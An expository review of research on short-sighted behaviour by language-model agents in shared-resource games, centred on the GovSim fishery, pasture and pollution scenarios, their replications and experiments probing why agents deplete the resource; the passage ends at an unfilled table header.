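# Short-termism in language-model agents: the empirical evidence

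## What counts as short-sighted behaviour, and three ways to explain it

Short-termism in language-model agents is a pattern of behaviour in which an agent takes an immediate gain and later loses more than it gained. The best-known cases come from simulations of a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, which groups of agents empty within a few rounds although each would have caught more by fishing less. In other experiments, a single agent mishandles delayed effects, or chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later. Impatience would explain this behaviour, but an agent can also empty a fishing ground because it gets the arithmetic wrong or expects the others to overfish.

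### How an agent plays a repeated game

A large language model is a program that continues text. It becomes an agent when other software acts on its text and reports the results back to it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a decision process that receives observations and selects actions under a standing objective, which changes the situation it faces next.

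In a repeated game, this loop runs through written prompts. Each round, the software sends the model the rules, the objective, a record of earlier rounds and a question, such as how many tons of fish to catch this month. The model writes a reply, usually some reasoning followed by a number. The software extracts the number, does the same for the other players, updates the game and writes the next prompt. The other players may be copies of the same model (self-play), other models, fixed programs or people. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had models play against one another, human-like strategies and people.

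Between rounds, the model keeps only what the next prompt contains, so the experimenter controls its memory by choosing how many of the most recent rounds the prompt includes. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this number from 0 to 80 in games of up to 500 rounds.

Because the prompt states the agent's objective, short-sighted behaviour can be defined fairly strictly as taking a smaller gain now that leads to a larger loss later, judged by that objective. A fishing agent that empties the lake may well be short-sighted if it was told to maximise its long-run income, but not if it was told to catch as much as possible this month. This definition does not assume any particular cause.

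### A lake with five fishers

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Fisheries, pastures and aquifers are the standard examples.

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built for *Cooperate or Collapse*, five fishers share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish for 12 months. At the start of each month, each fisher chooses how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the fishers ask for more than the lake contains, the simulation divides the stock among them at random, one ton at a time. The sustainability threshold is the most the group can take in a month without leaving less for the next. For a full lake, it is 50 tons, or 10 per fisher, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100.

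| What the fishers do | One fisher's total | Each of the other four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes 10 every month | 120 | 120 | 600 |
| Everyone takes all they can in month one | 20 on average | 20 on average | 100 |
| One takes 60 in month one, the others 10 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone takes 10, but one takes 60 in month 12 | 170 | 120 | 650 |

The third row shows the temptation to overfish. Four fishers take 10 tons each and the fifth takes the remaining 60, which empties the lake for good. The fifth fisher gives up 120 tons for 60, which reduces their total catch, but the trade can still be worthwhile for someone who cares less about fish next month than about fish today.

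Economists express that with a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the value of an outcome once for every round it lies in the future. Call it δ. Ten tons now count as 10, ten tons next month as 10δ, the month after as 10δ², and so on. Twelve months of restraint are then worth

10 × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δ¹¹) = 10 × (1 − δ¹²) / (1 − δ).

The grab is worth 60 tons, so the fisher breaks even where (1 − δ¹²) / (1 − δ) = 6. Solving this numerically gives a δ of about 0.86. The year of restraint is worth 71.8 tons at δ = 0.9, which is more than the grab, but only 46.6 tons at δ = 0.8.

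A monthly discount factor of 0.86 implies great impatience, since it makes a ton of fish a year from now worth only about a sixth of a ton today. A fisher with even roughly ordinary patience, who can rely on the other four to do the same, should leave the 60 tons where they are.

The same arithmetic applies to smaller excesses. Suppose the fisher takes 11 tons in month one instead of 10, and the five then share the sustainable catch equally. Forty-nine tons remain and grow to 98, which sustain a catch of 49. The group therefore catches one ton less each month for the rest of the year, and each fisher loses a fifth of a ton a month. The fisher who took the extra ton loses 2.2 tons over the next eleven months, and the break-even factor is again about 0.86.

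An agent's horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences of an action. It is easily confused with the discount factor, which is how much weight the agent gives later consequences relative to immediate ones. A fisher may consider the effects of fishing a full year ahead but give them little weight, or may care a great deal about next year but never consider how fishing now will affect it.

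### One grab, three possible causes

Suppose the fifth fisher does take 60 tons in month one. The catch itself is compatible with quite different fishers.

One fisher never worked out what would happen to the lake. Either it only compared 60 with 10 and saw that 60 was more, or it assumed that the lake refills however few fish remain. This is limited foresight. Such a fisher may value next month's fish exactly as much as this month's, but that doesn't affect its choice. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, distinguish limited planning from discounting. A discounting agent considers later consequences but gives them less weight, while an agent with limited planning fails to consider them. The two are hard to tell apart because, in the paper's equations, an agent that evaluates only the current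 step ranks its options exactly as an agent with a discount factor of 0 does.

Another fisher did all the sums correctly and expected the other four to empty the lake. If each of them asks for 100 tons, a fisher who asks for 10 gets at most 10, and one who also asks for 100 gets 20 on average. Nothing is left for month two either way, so asking for 100 is the best reply at every discount factor, including 1.

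The fisher doesn't have to be certain that the others will grab. Suppose it thinks that either all four will grab or all four will take 10 tons a month throughout. If it doesn't discount the future, it should hold back unless it puts the chance of a grab above six in seven. With a discount factor of 0.9, which on its own is patient enough for restraint, a 54 per cent chance is enough to make grabbing the better choice. Moderate impatience and moderate suspicion can therefore combine to make the fisher take the 60 tons when neither would alone.

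If the others would have held back, the suspicious fisher has lost 60 tons, and its behaviour counts as short-sighted by the definition above even though its foresight was fine. If they were about to empty the lake, it lost nothing by joining in.

An agent in self-play can fail to predict even its own copies. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had copies of one model choose targets at the same time, without communication, and asked each to predict the other's choice. The predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time in tasks where both had to pick the same target, but only about 30 per cent of the time where they had to pick different ones.

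The remaining possibility is that the fisher foresaw the empty lake and expected the others to show restraint, but took the fish anyway because it gave little weight to the later loss. This explanation, value weighting, covers how much weight an agent gives to later months and to the other fishers (some agents may also give weight to the lake itself). The break-even factor of 0.86 above applies to a fisher who counts only its own catch. A fisher who counts all five catches equally compares 100 tons for the group now with 50 tons a month for a year, so its break-even factor is about 0.5. If both fishers have a factor of 0.8, only the selfish one empties the lake, though they are equally patient.

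Saying that a language model "cares about" something can be misleading, because in this literature the phrase usually refers to the weights that best explain the model's choices. Researchers can estimate these weights without assuming that the model computes anything like them.

### When the fishers know the last month

The bottom row of the table shows a fisher who behaves well for eleven months and takes 60 tons in the twelfth. This fisher ends up with 170 tons, more than anyone else, but has not been short-sighted, because fish left in the lake after the last month are worth nothing to anybody. Even a group that shared everything would empty the lake in month 12, and each member would end up with 130 tons.

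Knowing which month is the last can remove the reason for restraint in every earlier month. In month 12, every self-interested fisher asks for everything. A ton left in the water in month 11 becomes at most two tons in month 12, and each fisher can expect a fifth of that, or 0.4 tons, so it is better to take the ton in month 11. The same reasoning then applies to month 10, and so on back to month one. Game theorists call this backward induction. Five fishers will empty the lake in the first month and catch 20 tons each if they care only about their own catch, do not discount the future, reason without error and know all this about one another.

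An early collapse in a game with an announced end is therefore poor evidence of short-sightedness. Experimenters can avoid this problem by leaving the end unannounced or uncertain. The GovSim prompts instruct each fisher to optimise income "in the long run over many months" and name no last month. The prompt used by Liu and colleagues gives a high chance, for example 99 per cent, of another round. Mathematically, a constant chance of continuing is equivalent to a discount factor. If the lake always had a 99 per cent chance of lasting another month, restraint would be worth 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 tons on average, against 60 for the grab. The two would be worth the same if the chance were five in six.

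### What economists had already established

The theory of the overfished lake is much older than language models. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced the depletion of fisheries to the sea's failure to yield economic rent, a lasting surplus over the cost of fishing. Where access is open and unregulated, competition for the catch eliminates that surplus. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made the idea famous with the example of a shared pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals, and "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". The eleventh ton in the lake has the same structure, with the fraction equal to one fifth.

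People who share a resource do not always ruin it. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) documented communities that had sustained theirs through monitoring, graduated sanctions and rules they made themselves.

The theory also changed once economists modelled stocks that regrow and users who anticipate one another. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two self-interested users of one fish population. The stock in their model settles at a positive level, as Akao and Sorger (2012) point out in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, but that level is lower than it would be under joint management. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, worked out every equilibrium of such games in which users respond only to the current stock. They found that users may underuse the resource rather than overuse it, but always end up worse off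 than they could be.

Sorger (1998), in *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, showed that all-out exploitation of a shared resource is an equilibrium if there are enough users, if they are impatient enough, or if each can harvest enough. Sufficiently patient users can do better, especially if they can credibly threaten to punish overharvesting later.

The same lake with the same fishers can thus have both a good equilibrium and a ruinous one, and which one the fishers reach depends on what they expect of each other. Akao and Sorger take practically any path of a resource that follows a rule without sudden jumps, and construct a game in which users who all act in their own best interest produce that path. They choose the users' preferences to fit, including valuing the stock itself and, where necessary, discounting the future heavily. Anyone who infers an agent's preferences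 from a curve of falling fish stocks can likewise choose preferences to fit the curve, which is a reason to doubt the inference.

### Telling the causes apart

Depletion alone, then, does not show what caused it. Finding out requires an experiment that changes one possible cause while holding some of the others fixed.

The simplest way to test whether distrust of other fishers explains overfishing is to remove them. Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, did this with 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, who each managed a simulated fish stock with exclusive rights to it. They still built up 60 per cent too much fishing capacity on average and drove the stock 15 per cent below its best level. Competition cannot explain these results, which Moxnes attributed to participants misreading how the stock responds to fishing. Likewise, distrust cannot explain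 why an agent empties a lake that it alone fishes.

A second design replaces the other players with a fixed program and tells the agent what the program will do. Abels and colleagues paired language models with scripted partners, disclosed the script in the prompt and varied the length of the game from one round to five. In the lake example, four fishers would take 10 tons every month, whatever the fifth does, for a known number of months. Each month, the fifth fisher can take 60 tons now, or take 10 now and have the chance to take 60 next month. Anyone with a discount factor above five sixths waits until the last month to take 60. A fisher who considers only the current month takes 60 immediately, however many months remain.

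An impatient fisher, who considers the whole year but has a monthly discount factor of 0.8, also takes all 60 tons in the first month. Changing the prices can distinguish the two fishers. If fish caught in the first month sell at half price, 60 tons bring in only what 30 normally would. The impatient fisher now waits, because 10 tons at half price and 60 at full price a month later are worth 5 + 0.8 × 60 = 53. The fisher who looks only at the current month compares 30 with 5 and still takes all 60 tons. If prices stay the same but the prompt states that a catch of 60 will leave the lake empty, the fisher with the short horizon should change its behaviour and the impatient one should not, though such a sentence may also hint at what the experimenter would like to see.

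Real agents will not fit neatly into one explanation, since the same agent may plan ahead in some rounds and not in others, or be both slightly suspicious and slightly impatient. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences, discounting and limited planning jointly, using many games with different stakes, so that uncertainty about each carries over into the estimates of the others.

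## The GovSim commons experiments and their replications

Much of the evidence that language-model agents overuse shared resources comes from GovSim or its adaptations. Piatti and colleagues built GovSim as a benchmark for comparing models, and most of the models they tested in 2024 emptied its simulated lake of fish within a month or two. Other teams have since rerun the experiment, mostly using the fishery, the easiest of its scenarios.

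### How a month runs

The lake with five fishers is one of three scenarios. In the pasture scenario, five shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and each decides how many flocks of sheep to graze. One flock eats one hectare a month. In the pollution scenario, five factory owners share a river, and every pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1 per cent of its water. The remaining grass or clean water regrows just as the fish do, so the arithmetic is the same in all three.

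Five copies of one model play under the names John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. At the start of each month, each agent privately chooses how much to harvest, and the software carries out all five choices at once. A moderator (the mayor, in the fishery) then announces who took how much. The agents discuss this in a group chat, where each speaker chooses who speaks next. Afterwards, each agent notes anything from the conversation it needs for planning, and the software can include these notes in later prompts. Then the resource regrows. If the stock falls below 5 units, nobody can harvest anything more. Otherwise the run lasts 12 months.

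The agents make their first harvest before they have a chance to talk. A group that takes everything in the first month has never talked, so its failure is not evidence of how well the model negotiates.

### What the agents know

The fishery prompt gives the lake's capacity, the doubling rule and the price of fish ($1,000 a ton). It also includes a worked example in which five fishermen catch 30 of 90 tons and the remaining 60 grow back to 100. The request for a catch size ends with an instruction to think step by step. Piatti and colleagues chose the wording to avoid nudging models towards cooperation or greed.

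The prompt sets long-run income as the goal and gives no final month, so the agents have no reason to take extra fish in month 12. It also omits the 5-ton cut-off, although an agent can work out that an empty lake stays empty because the stock grows by doubling. Agents aren't told that the other four fishermen are copies of the same model. An agent that knew this could reason that the others would probably make the same choice it did.

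### What GovSim measures

Survival time is the number of months the resource lasts, and the survival rate is the share of runs in which it lasts all 12. Gain is the total amount an agent collects over the run. Efficiency compares the group's total harvest with the 600 units that five agents could take sustainably in a year. Equality, which Piatti and colleagues compute from the Gini coefficient, reaches 100 per cent when all five agents collect the same amount. Over-usage is the percentage of harvests above the sustainability threshold.

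A group that empties a full resource in the first month has an average gain of 20, a sixth of what it could have had.

A group can survive without playing well, since one that hardly fishes at all will keep its lake for the whole year. Its low gain shows how much it loses by being too cautious.

### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, running each model 15 times, five times in each scenario. Eleven models never kept any resource going for a year. Seven of them, including Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Haiku, used up the resource in the first month of every run. The other five models succeeded at least once. The table gives the number of runs that lasted 12 months, with the average gain per agent in brackets.

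| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Survival rate over all 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 (71) | 1 of 5 (58) | 2 of 5 (69) | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 of 5 (56) | 4 of 5 (99) | 0 of 5 (20) | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 (109) | 0 of 5 (23) | 1 of 5 (55) | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 (49) | 0 of 5 (28) | 1 of 5 (32) | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 (33) | 0 of 5 (22) | 0 of 5 (40) | 6.7% |

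People usually quote the right-hand column, especially the finding that no model survived more than 54 per cent of the time, but this average combines very different results from the three scenarios. GPT-4-turbo survived every fishery run, but its pasture lasted only two months in each run. Claude-3 Opus did well on the pasture, but its river collapsed in the first month of every pollution run. Together, the five models survived 16 of 25 fishery runs, 5 of 25 pasture runs and 4 of 25 pollution runs.

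GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, but its fishers were far too cautious, averaging just under six tons a month each when they could safely have taken ten. Six tons is also each fisher's share of the 30-ton catch in the prompt's worked example. This may be a coincidence, but if GPT-4o was copying the example, its perfect survival record in the fishery is little evidence of how far ahead it looked.

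### Why did the fishery go better?

Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing may be easier for the models because a fisher has to reason only about fish, while a shepherd has to connect sheep with grass and a factory owner widgets with clean water. They did not test this idea, and it doesn't fit Claude-3 Opus, which did better on the pasture than on the lake. The extra step is also very easy, since one flock eats one hectare.

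The prompts also differ in other ways. The pasture prompt refers to income "over the long term" but leaves out the fishery prompt's mention of many months. The pasture is also Hardin's own example of a ruined commons, so a model trained on a lot of text about it might expect the other shepherds to overgraze. A proper test of the explanation would need to change one feature at a time, for example by asking the shepherds to choose hectares of grass instead of flocks.

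A fixed discount factor can't easily explain the gap between scenarios, because GPT-4-turbo would have to be patient as a fisherman and very impatient as a shepherd, although the payoffs are identical. Limited foresight explains the gap more easily, since a model may get a calculation right in one wording and wrong in another. Different expectations about fishermen and shepherds could also produce it.

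Piatti and colleagues attribute the agents' failures to not simulating long-term effects. To find out why agents fail, they added a universalization hint about what happens if everyone overfishes, removed the conversation, introduced a greedy newcomer and tested the underlying skills separately.

### The first replication

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They had about 70 hours of computing time, which limited them to three runs per set-up and eight of the original models. They left out Claude because of its cost.

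The replication confirmed both of the original claims it tested, that only the largest models sustain the lake and that the universalization hint helps weaker ones. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived all 12 months in every run, while GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the Llama models failed within two months. The replication also reproduced GPT-4o's excessive caution, with an average gain of 71.3 tons, compared with 71.4 in the original.

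The two studies agree less well on the other measures. Llama-2-13B emptied the lake in month one in both, but Piatti and colleagues report over-usage of 35 per cent and Curvo and colleagues report 100 per cent. The replication also reports an average gain of 30 tons for Llama-2-7B in runs that lasted one month, which is impossible because a lake of 100 tons holds only 20 for each of five fishers. Survival is therefore the safest measure to compare across the two studies.

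Curvo and colleagues also tested four new models. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, survived every run and caught 119.4 of a possible 120 tons. GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models failed within the first two months.

GPT-4o-mini's failure looks more like a mistake about regrowth than indifference to next month. Its five fishers ended up with exactly 20 tons each in every run, which is the whole lake divided by five, when they should have divided the sustainable catch by five. In a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, GPT-4o-mini again took 20 tons in the first month. Its stated reason afterwards was to get a good catch while leaving enough fish for everyone. A model's account of its own choice is weak evidence, but this one fits the numbers.

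After the four DeepSeek-V3 agents proposed a limit of 10 tons, GPT-4o-mini kept to it, and the lake lasted the year in every run. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can guide weak ones, but other mixtures did worse. Four GPT-4-turbo agents had a perfect score among themselves, but when one GPT-4o-mini agent joined them, the lake collapsed after 3.7 months on average. With three or four GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, the lake seldom survived the first month.

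Curvo and colleagues also translated the prompts into Japanese, expecting that text from a more collectivist culture might encourage cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 again lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11, down from 12, and GPT-4o-mini again lasted one. They reported no significant effect of language, but they give no measure of variation for these results. DeepSeek-V3's gain also fell by more than a quarter, from 119.4 to 85.8 tons, so the language may have affected how it fished even though the lake survived.

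### The house full of trash

The most surprising result in the replication came from a new scenario, in which five housemates must take out trash that accumulates. This requires time and effort, and the house becomes unlivable once the trash reaches 100 units. The scenario has the same mathematical structure as the fishery, but the shared stock is something to get rid of.

Models that had emptied the lake almost at once now lasted the year. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-2-13B, both Llama-3 models and Qwen2.5-7B survived all 12 months in every run. Llama-2-7B lasted 11 months on average and Mistral-7B lasted 8, while the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B failed immediately. The agents also behaved more erratically than in the fishery, and they discussed taking turns, which the fishers never did.

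Curvo and colleagues explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to obtain a gain. Another possible explanation is that the models tend to answer with large numbers. Naming a large number ruins the resource in the fishery but gets plenty of trash taken out in the house, so a model with this tendency would fail the first task and succeed at the second even if it looked equally far ahead in both. The same models might still look short-sighted in a version where restraint required a large number, but the experiment did not include one.

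### Does a model have to be large?

Two further replications challenged the claim about size more strongly because they included reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A distilled model is a smaller model trained on a larger model's output.

*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original pattern of larger models doing better. It then added the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, one of its distilled variants and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. The models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size but needed more computation.

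Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, rejected the claim that only the largest models succeed. Their main counterexample is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which sustains the resource with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the 2024 experiments, Llama-3-70B, which has five times as many parameters, emptied every resource in the first month. Silverio and colleagues confirmed that the universalization hint helps, but they attribute most of the benefit to the number in the hint.

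The early failures plausibly had much to do with models not working out the consequences of their actions. Training in step-by-step reasoning should help a model predict that an empty lake will stay empty, but there is no obvious reason it should make the model give more weight to next month's income. The comparison can't prove this explanation, because a model from 2025 differs from one released in 2024 in many other ways, including its training data.

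### Where scores stand now

Scores for models released since 2024 are scattered, and nobody appears to have published a run of the unmodified protocol on the strongest models of 2026. The 53.3 per cent figure is therefore a result for the best models of early 2024 and does not establish the limit of what language models can do now.

The recent experiments closest to GovSim mostly show better survival. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on invented documents about why people use AI. When a copy trained on stories of helpful users joined four reference agents, 14 of 15 groups sustained a shared resource for 12 months. When the added copy was trained on documents saying that users mostly exploit others, all 15 groups failed. In the original fishery runs, the much larger Qwen-72B never lasted the full year. The training differs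 from the original protocol, but the reference agents were able to sustain the resource alongside a copy trained on stories of helpful users.

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran the fishery with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They added statements to the prompt about how the agents regard, trust or influence one another, and compared the results with a baseline without them. Their main results combine several measures into one weighted score, so they cannot be converted into survival rates, but they show that wording still matters for some models. When all the stated relations were positive, GPT-4.1 stayed close to its baseline in groups of five, Llama-3.3-70B improved substantially in several set-ups, and GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

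For stronger models, the closest evidence is *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* by Borah (2026). In its version with four equal agents, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B survived every run, while o4-mini survived 40 per cent of runs. These results aren't comparable to GovSim scores, because the game also rewards agents for what they leave in the pool. An agent that takes one more unit gains 1 point but immediately loses 0.75 points from its share of the remaining stock, so by holding back it gives up only 0.25 points in the short run. This makes the game much easier than GovSim, where GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month of every run by Curvo and colleagues. The failures of o4-mini, a reasoning model, are more surprising in such an easy game, and they are a reason not to assume that reasoning training always helps.

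Changes to the rules can also make the game harder. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini passed all five runs of one GovSim variant but no runs of two others.

Curvo and colleagues tested the original rules only in the fishery, and Shen and colleagues also used only the fishery. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo had already survived every run there in 2024. Testing new models in the pasture and the river would be more useful, because most of the best models failed in those scenarios.

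### How much fifteen runs can show

A survival rate of 53.3 per cent is 8 runs out of 15. Even if those runs were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate from about 30 to 75 per cent. The three leading models are one run apart, so their order is almost uninformative. There is much stronger evidence that they outperform the seven models that failed in the first month of every run.

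But the runs are not really independent. Piatti and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most likely next word. Given the same prompt, it should produce nearly the same answer in every run, although they note that some randomness remains in the computing process and in the companies' services. Five collapses out of five may therefore be the same bad answer given five times. This also explains why a model can succeed in every run of one scenario and fail in every run of another. Shen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which gives a better picture of how much a model's behaviour varies.

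Using identical agents magnifies the problem because they can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose a model mistakenly treats 20 tons as a safe catch. If one fisher in five makes this mistake and the others take 10 tons each, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80, and the group has a chance to talk. If all five make it, the lake is empty before they can talk. A collapse in GovSim can therefore make a model look more reckless than it would in a mixed group. Self-play can also make a good model look better than it would in a mixed group, because it never has to deal with agents that fish differently.

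Finally, the models' training data may have included similar scenarios. Overfished lakes and overgrazed pastures are standard textbook examples, and Piatti and colleagues published their prompts and code, so later models may have been trained on material about GovSim itself. A model could then take 10 tons because it recognises the puzzle, without working out what will happen to the fish. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-turbo failed on the pasture, the most famous example, but it makes the improvement since 2024 harder to interpret. Changing the growth rate or the number of fishers would help to distinguish recognition from reasoning, since an agent that had memorised the answer would still take 10 tons when 10 was no longer safe.

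## GovSim experiments that test why the agents fail

Piatti and colleagues ran four experiments to test why agents fail in their benchmark, and other researchers have since told agents explicitly to think about the future. The results mostly suggest that the agents either cannot work out the consequences of a harvest or do not use what they work out. But nearly every experiment changes several possible causes at once.

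### Testing the arithmetic on its own

Piatti and colleagues wrote four tests, each with 150 questions that differ only in their numbers. Every question includes the rules of the game and the current stock, which varies between 10 and 100 units. In the fishery version, the models had to:

- predict next month's stock if each fisher catches a given amount
- say how much they would catch this month, with any answer up to the sustainability threshold counting as correct
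- calculate the most each fisher can catch without shrinking the stock, assuming that all five catch the same
- do the same calculation when the question leaves out the assumption of equal catches

With 30 tons in the lake, the answer to both calculations is 3 tons each, because that leaves 15 tons, which double to 30.

Models that scored higher on the tests sustained their resources for longer. Piatti and colleagues measured this relationship with R-squared, the share of the variation in survival time that a straight-line fit to the test score explains. R-squared was 0.69 for predicting the stock, 0.92 for choosing a catch, 0.76 for the calculation with equal catches and 0.82 for the calculation without that assumption.

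The 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because the agents answer the same question in that test as they do every month in the game. A model that requests too much in the test will probably request too much in the game, whatever its reason. Piatti and colleagues describe the test behind the 0.82 as forming a belief about the other agents, but it only checks whether a model assumes equal shares without a reminder. A model could pass it and still expect the other agents to empty the lake.

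The correlations can't single out one skill. The sixteen models range from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4o, and the stronger ones are better at almost everything, including arithmetic, following instructions and keeping track of a long prompt. A test of an unrelated skill, such as French grammar, would probably predict survival too. The four R-squared values are also hard to rank, because with only sixteen models, a value of 0.76 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9.

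Later models can pass such tests and still take too much. Borah tested six models on a game in which one agent, the king, moves last and can take everything that remains. All six scored at least 92 per cent on choosing between taking a large amount immediately and a restrained strategy that yields more over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini also scored 100 per cent on choosing a sustainable amount, yet as king it took 96 per cent of the remaining pool on average.

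In the fishery tests, Llama-3-70B always calculated the safe catch correctly, assuming equal shares, but when asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4 per cent of the time. Inability to calculate the threshold therefore doesn't explain its failure, but limited foresight might, since it predicted next month's stock correctly in only 16 per cent of questions. Claude-3 Haiku, by contrast, could rarely calculate the safe catch.

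Piatti and colleagues also report that, averaged over the three scenarios, no model deciding in isolation chose a sustainable harvest more than 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so 53 per cent of the time in the fishery, 27 per cent in the pasture and 9 per cent in the pollution scenario. The test is harder than the game for a careful model because it includes nearly empty lakes. GPT-4o's usual catch of six tons is sustainable in a full lake but not in one that holds 30 tons.

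"In isolation" means without discussion. The prompt still describes four other fishers, so a model that expects them to overfish has a reason to fail this test as well. No experiment tested these models as the only fisher on a lake, which would have removed that reason.

### A sentence about what happens if everyone overfishes

Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Piatti and colleagues thought that an agent inclined to take as many fish as it can might take fewer if it imagined all five agents doing the same. They therefore added a warning to each agent's memory that "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month", with the current threshold in place of F.

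The warning increased average survival time by 4 months, average gain by 29 units and efficiency by 24 percentage points. The gain and efficiency figures are the same result in different units, since 29 is 24 per cent of the 120 units an agent can sustainably collect. These averages cover every model except Claude-3 Opus, which was too expensive to rerun. The scores in the paper's appendix imply that survival time rose by about six months in the fishery, four in the pasture and three in the pollution scenario, excluding the two models that already survived every fishery run.

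Piatti and colleagues take this as a sign that the sentence makes the long-term consequences of overfishing more salient. But the sentence also gives the agent the result of the calculation, so it doesn't have to work out what would happen if everyone fished as it did. The paper defines the threshold for the whole group, which would make F 50 tons for a full lake, but the pollution version of the prompt gives 10 per factory owner. The catches also fit a per-person figure. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the sentence, but caught exactly 120 tons per fisher over the year with it, or 10 a month.

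The fishery results of four models show why this matters.

| Model | Correct equal-shares calculations | Sustainable choices when asked for a catch | Survival in months, without and with the sentence | Gain in tons, without and with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1% | 1% | 1 and 1 | 20 and 20 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 9% | 0% | 1 and 12 | 20 and 109 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 4% | 1 and 12 | 20 and 79 |
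| GPT-4o | 97% | 53% | 12 and 12 | 71 and 117 |

Claude-3 Haiku probably benefited from being given the number, which it could rarely have calculated. Llama-3-70B could already calculate it, so the explanation that Piatti and colleagues prefer fits that model better. They think the sentence drew its attention to a calculation it would not otherwise have made. But the sentence doesn't always work. Llama-2-13B did not act on it, and Llama-3-70B still ruined the pasture in the first month of every run, although it got 97 per cent of the pasture calculations right.

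GPT-4o's result is the best evidence against reading the sentence as a moral appeal. Its fishers were already sustaining the lake, and the sentence made them catch almost two thirds more. An appeal to conscience should not make a cautious fisher take more fish, but learning that 10 tons is safe easily could. The wording also contains no praise or blame, and a selfish fisher who wants a steady income would find it just as useful. The sentence may still have had a moral effect on the models that had been overfishing, because "what if everyone did that?" is such a familiar moral argument that a model may respond to the phrase itself.

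The number may also help the fishers coordinate. All five receive the same sentence, and 10 tons is an obvious amount for them to settle on. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the others have received it, but an agent may well assume so, or take "everyone" as a hint about how the others will behave. In that case, the sentence changes what the agent expects of the others as well as its foresight. Showing the sentence to only one fisher, and telling that fisher that the others haven't seen it, would separate the two effects.

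An agent might also copy the number without considering the lake. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models, including GPT-5.4, choose how much to take from a shared pool in a single-round game. Pre-filling a number in the prompt made the models more likely, on average, to choose it. This held for all six numbers tested, including 26, which is neither best for the group nor what self-interested players would settle on. The size of the effect varied greatly with the wording, and the models had to answer without explaining themselves, whereas GovSim's prompts call for step-by-step reasoning. A control with a wrong number would still be worth running in GovSim. If the sentence gave 15 tons for a full lake, an agent that merely copies would take 15, while one that checks the arithmetic would not.

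Curvo and colleagues used the original wording, so their replication confirms the effect without separating these explanations.

Universalization can also work with no number in the prompt and no morality. *Kant-Q* (2026) trains a program that uses no language on the GovSim fishery. The program learns by trial and error which single action earns the highest reward if all the fishers take it, with a discount factor of 0.9, and each fisher ends up with the full 120 tons. It never evaluates taking 60 tons while the others take 10, because it scores each action as if the others will take it too. So genuine universalization solves the problem partly by fixing what each agent expects of the others. The sentence in GovSim may not cause this reasoning, since an agent can follow it by reading off the number.

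### Removing the conversation

Piatti and colleagues reran the simulation with GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B, but without the monthly discussion. The share of harvests above the sustainability threshold rose by about 22 percentage points. But the resource lasted about one month less on average, and the average gain fell by 4 units. Neither difference is statistically significant. One agent can exceed its safe share without harming the resource if the others take less than theirs. This is how GPT-4o's fishers, without discussion, took more than their safe share in 32 per cent of harvests and still survived every run.

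These averages combine very different results. The number of months each resource lasted with and without discussion was:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
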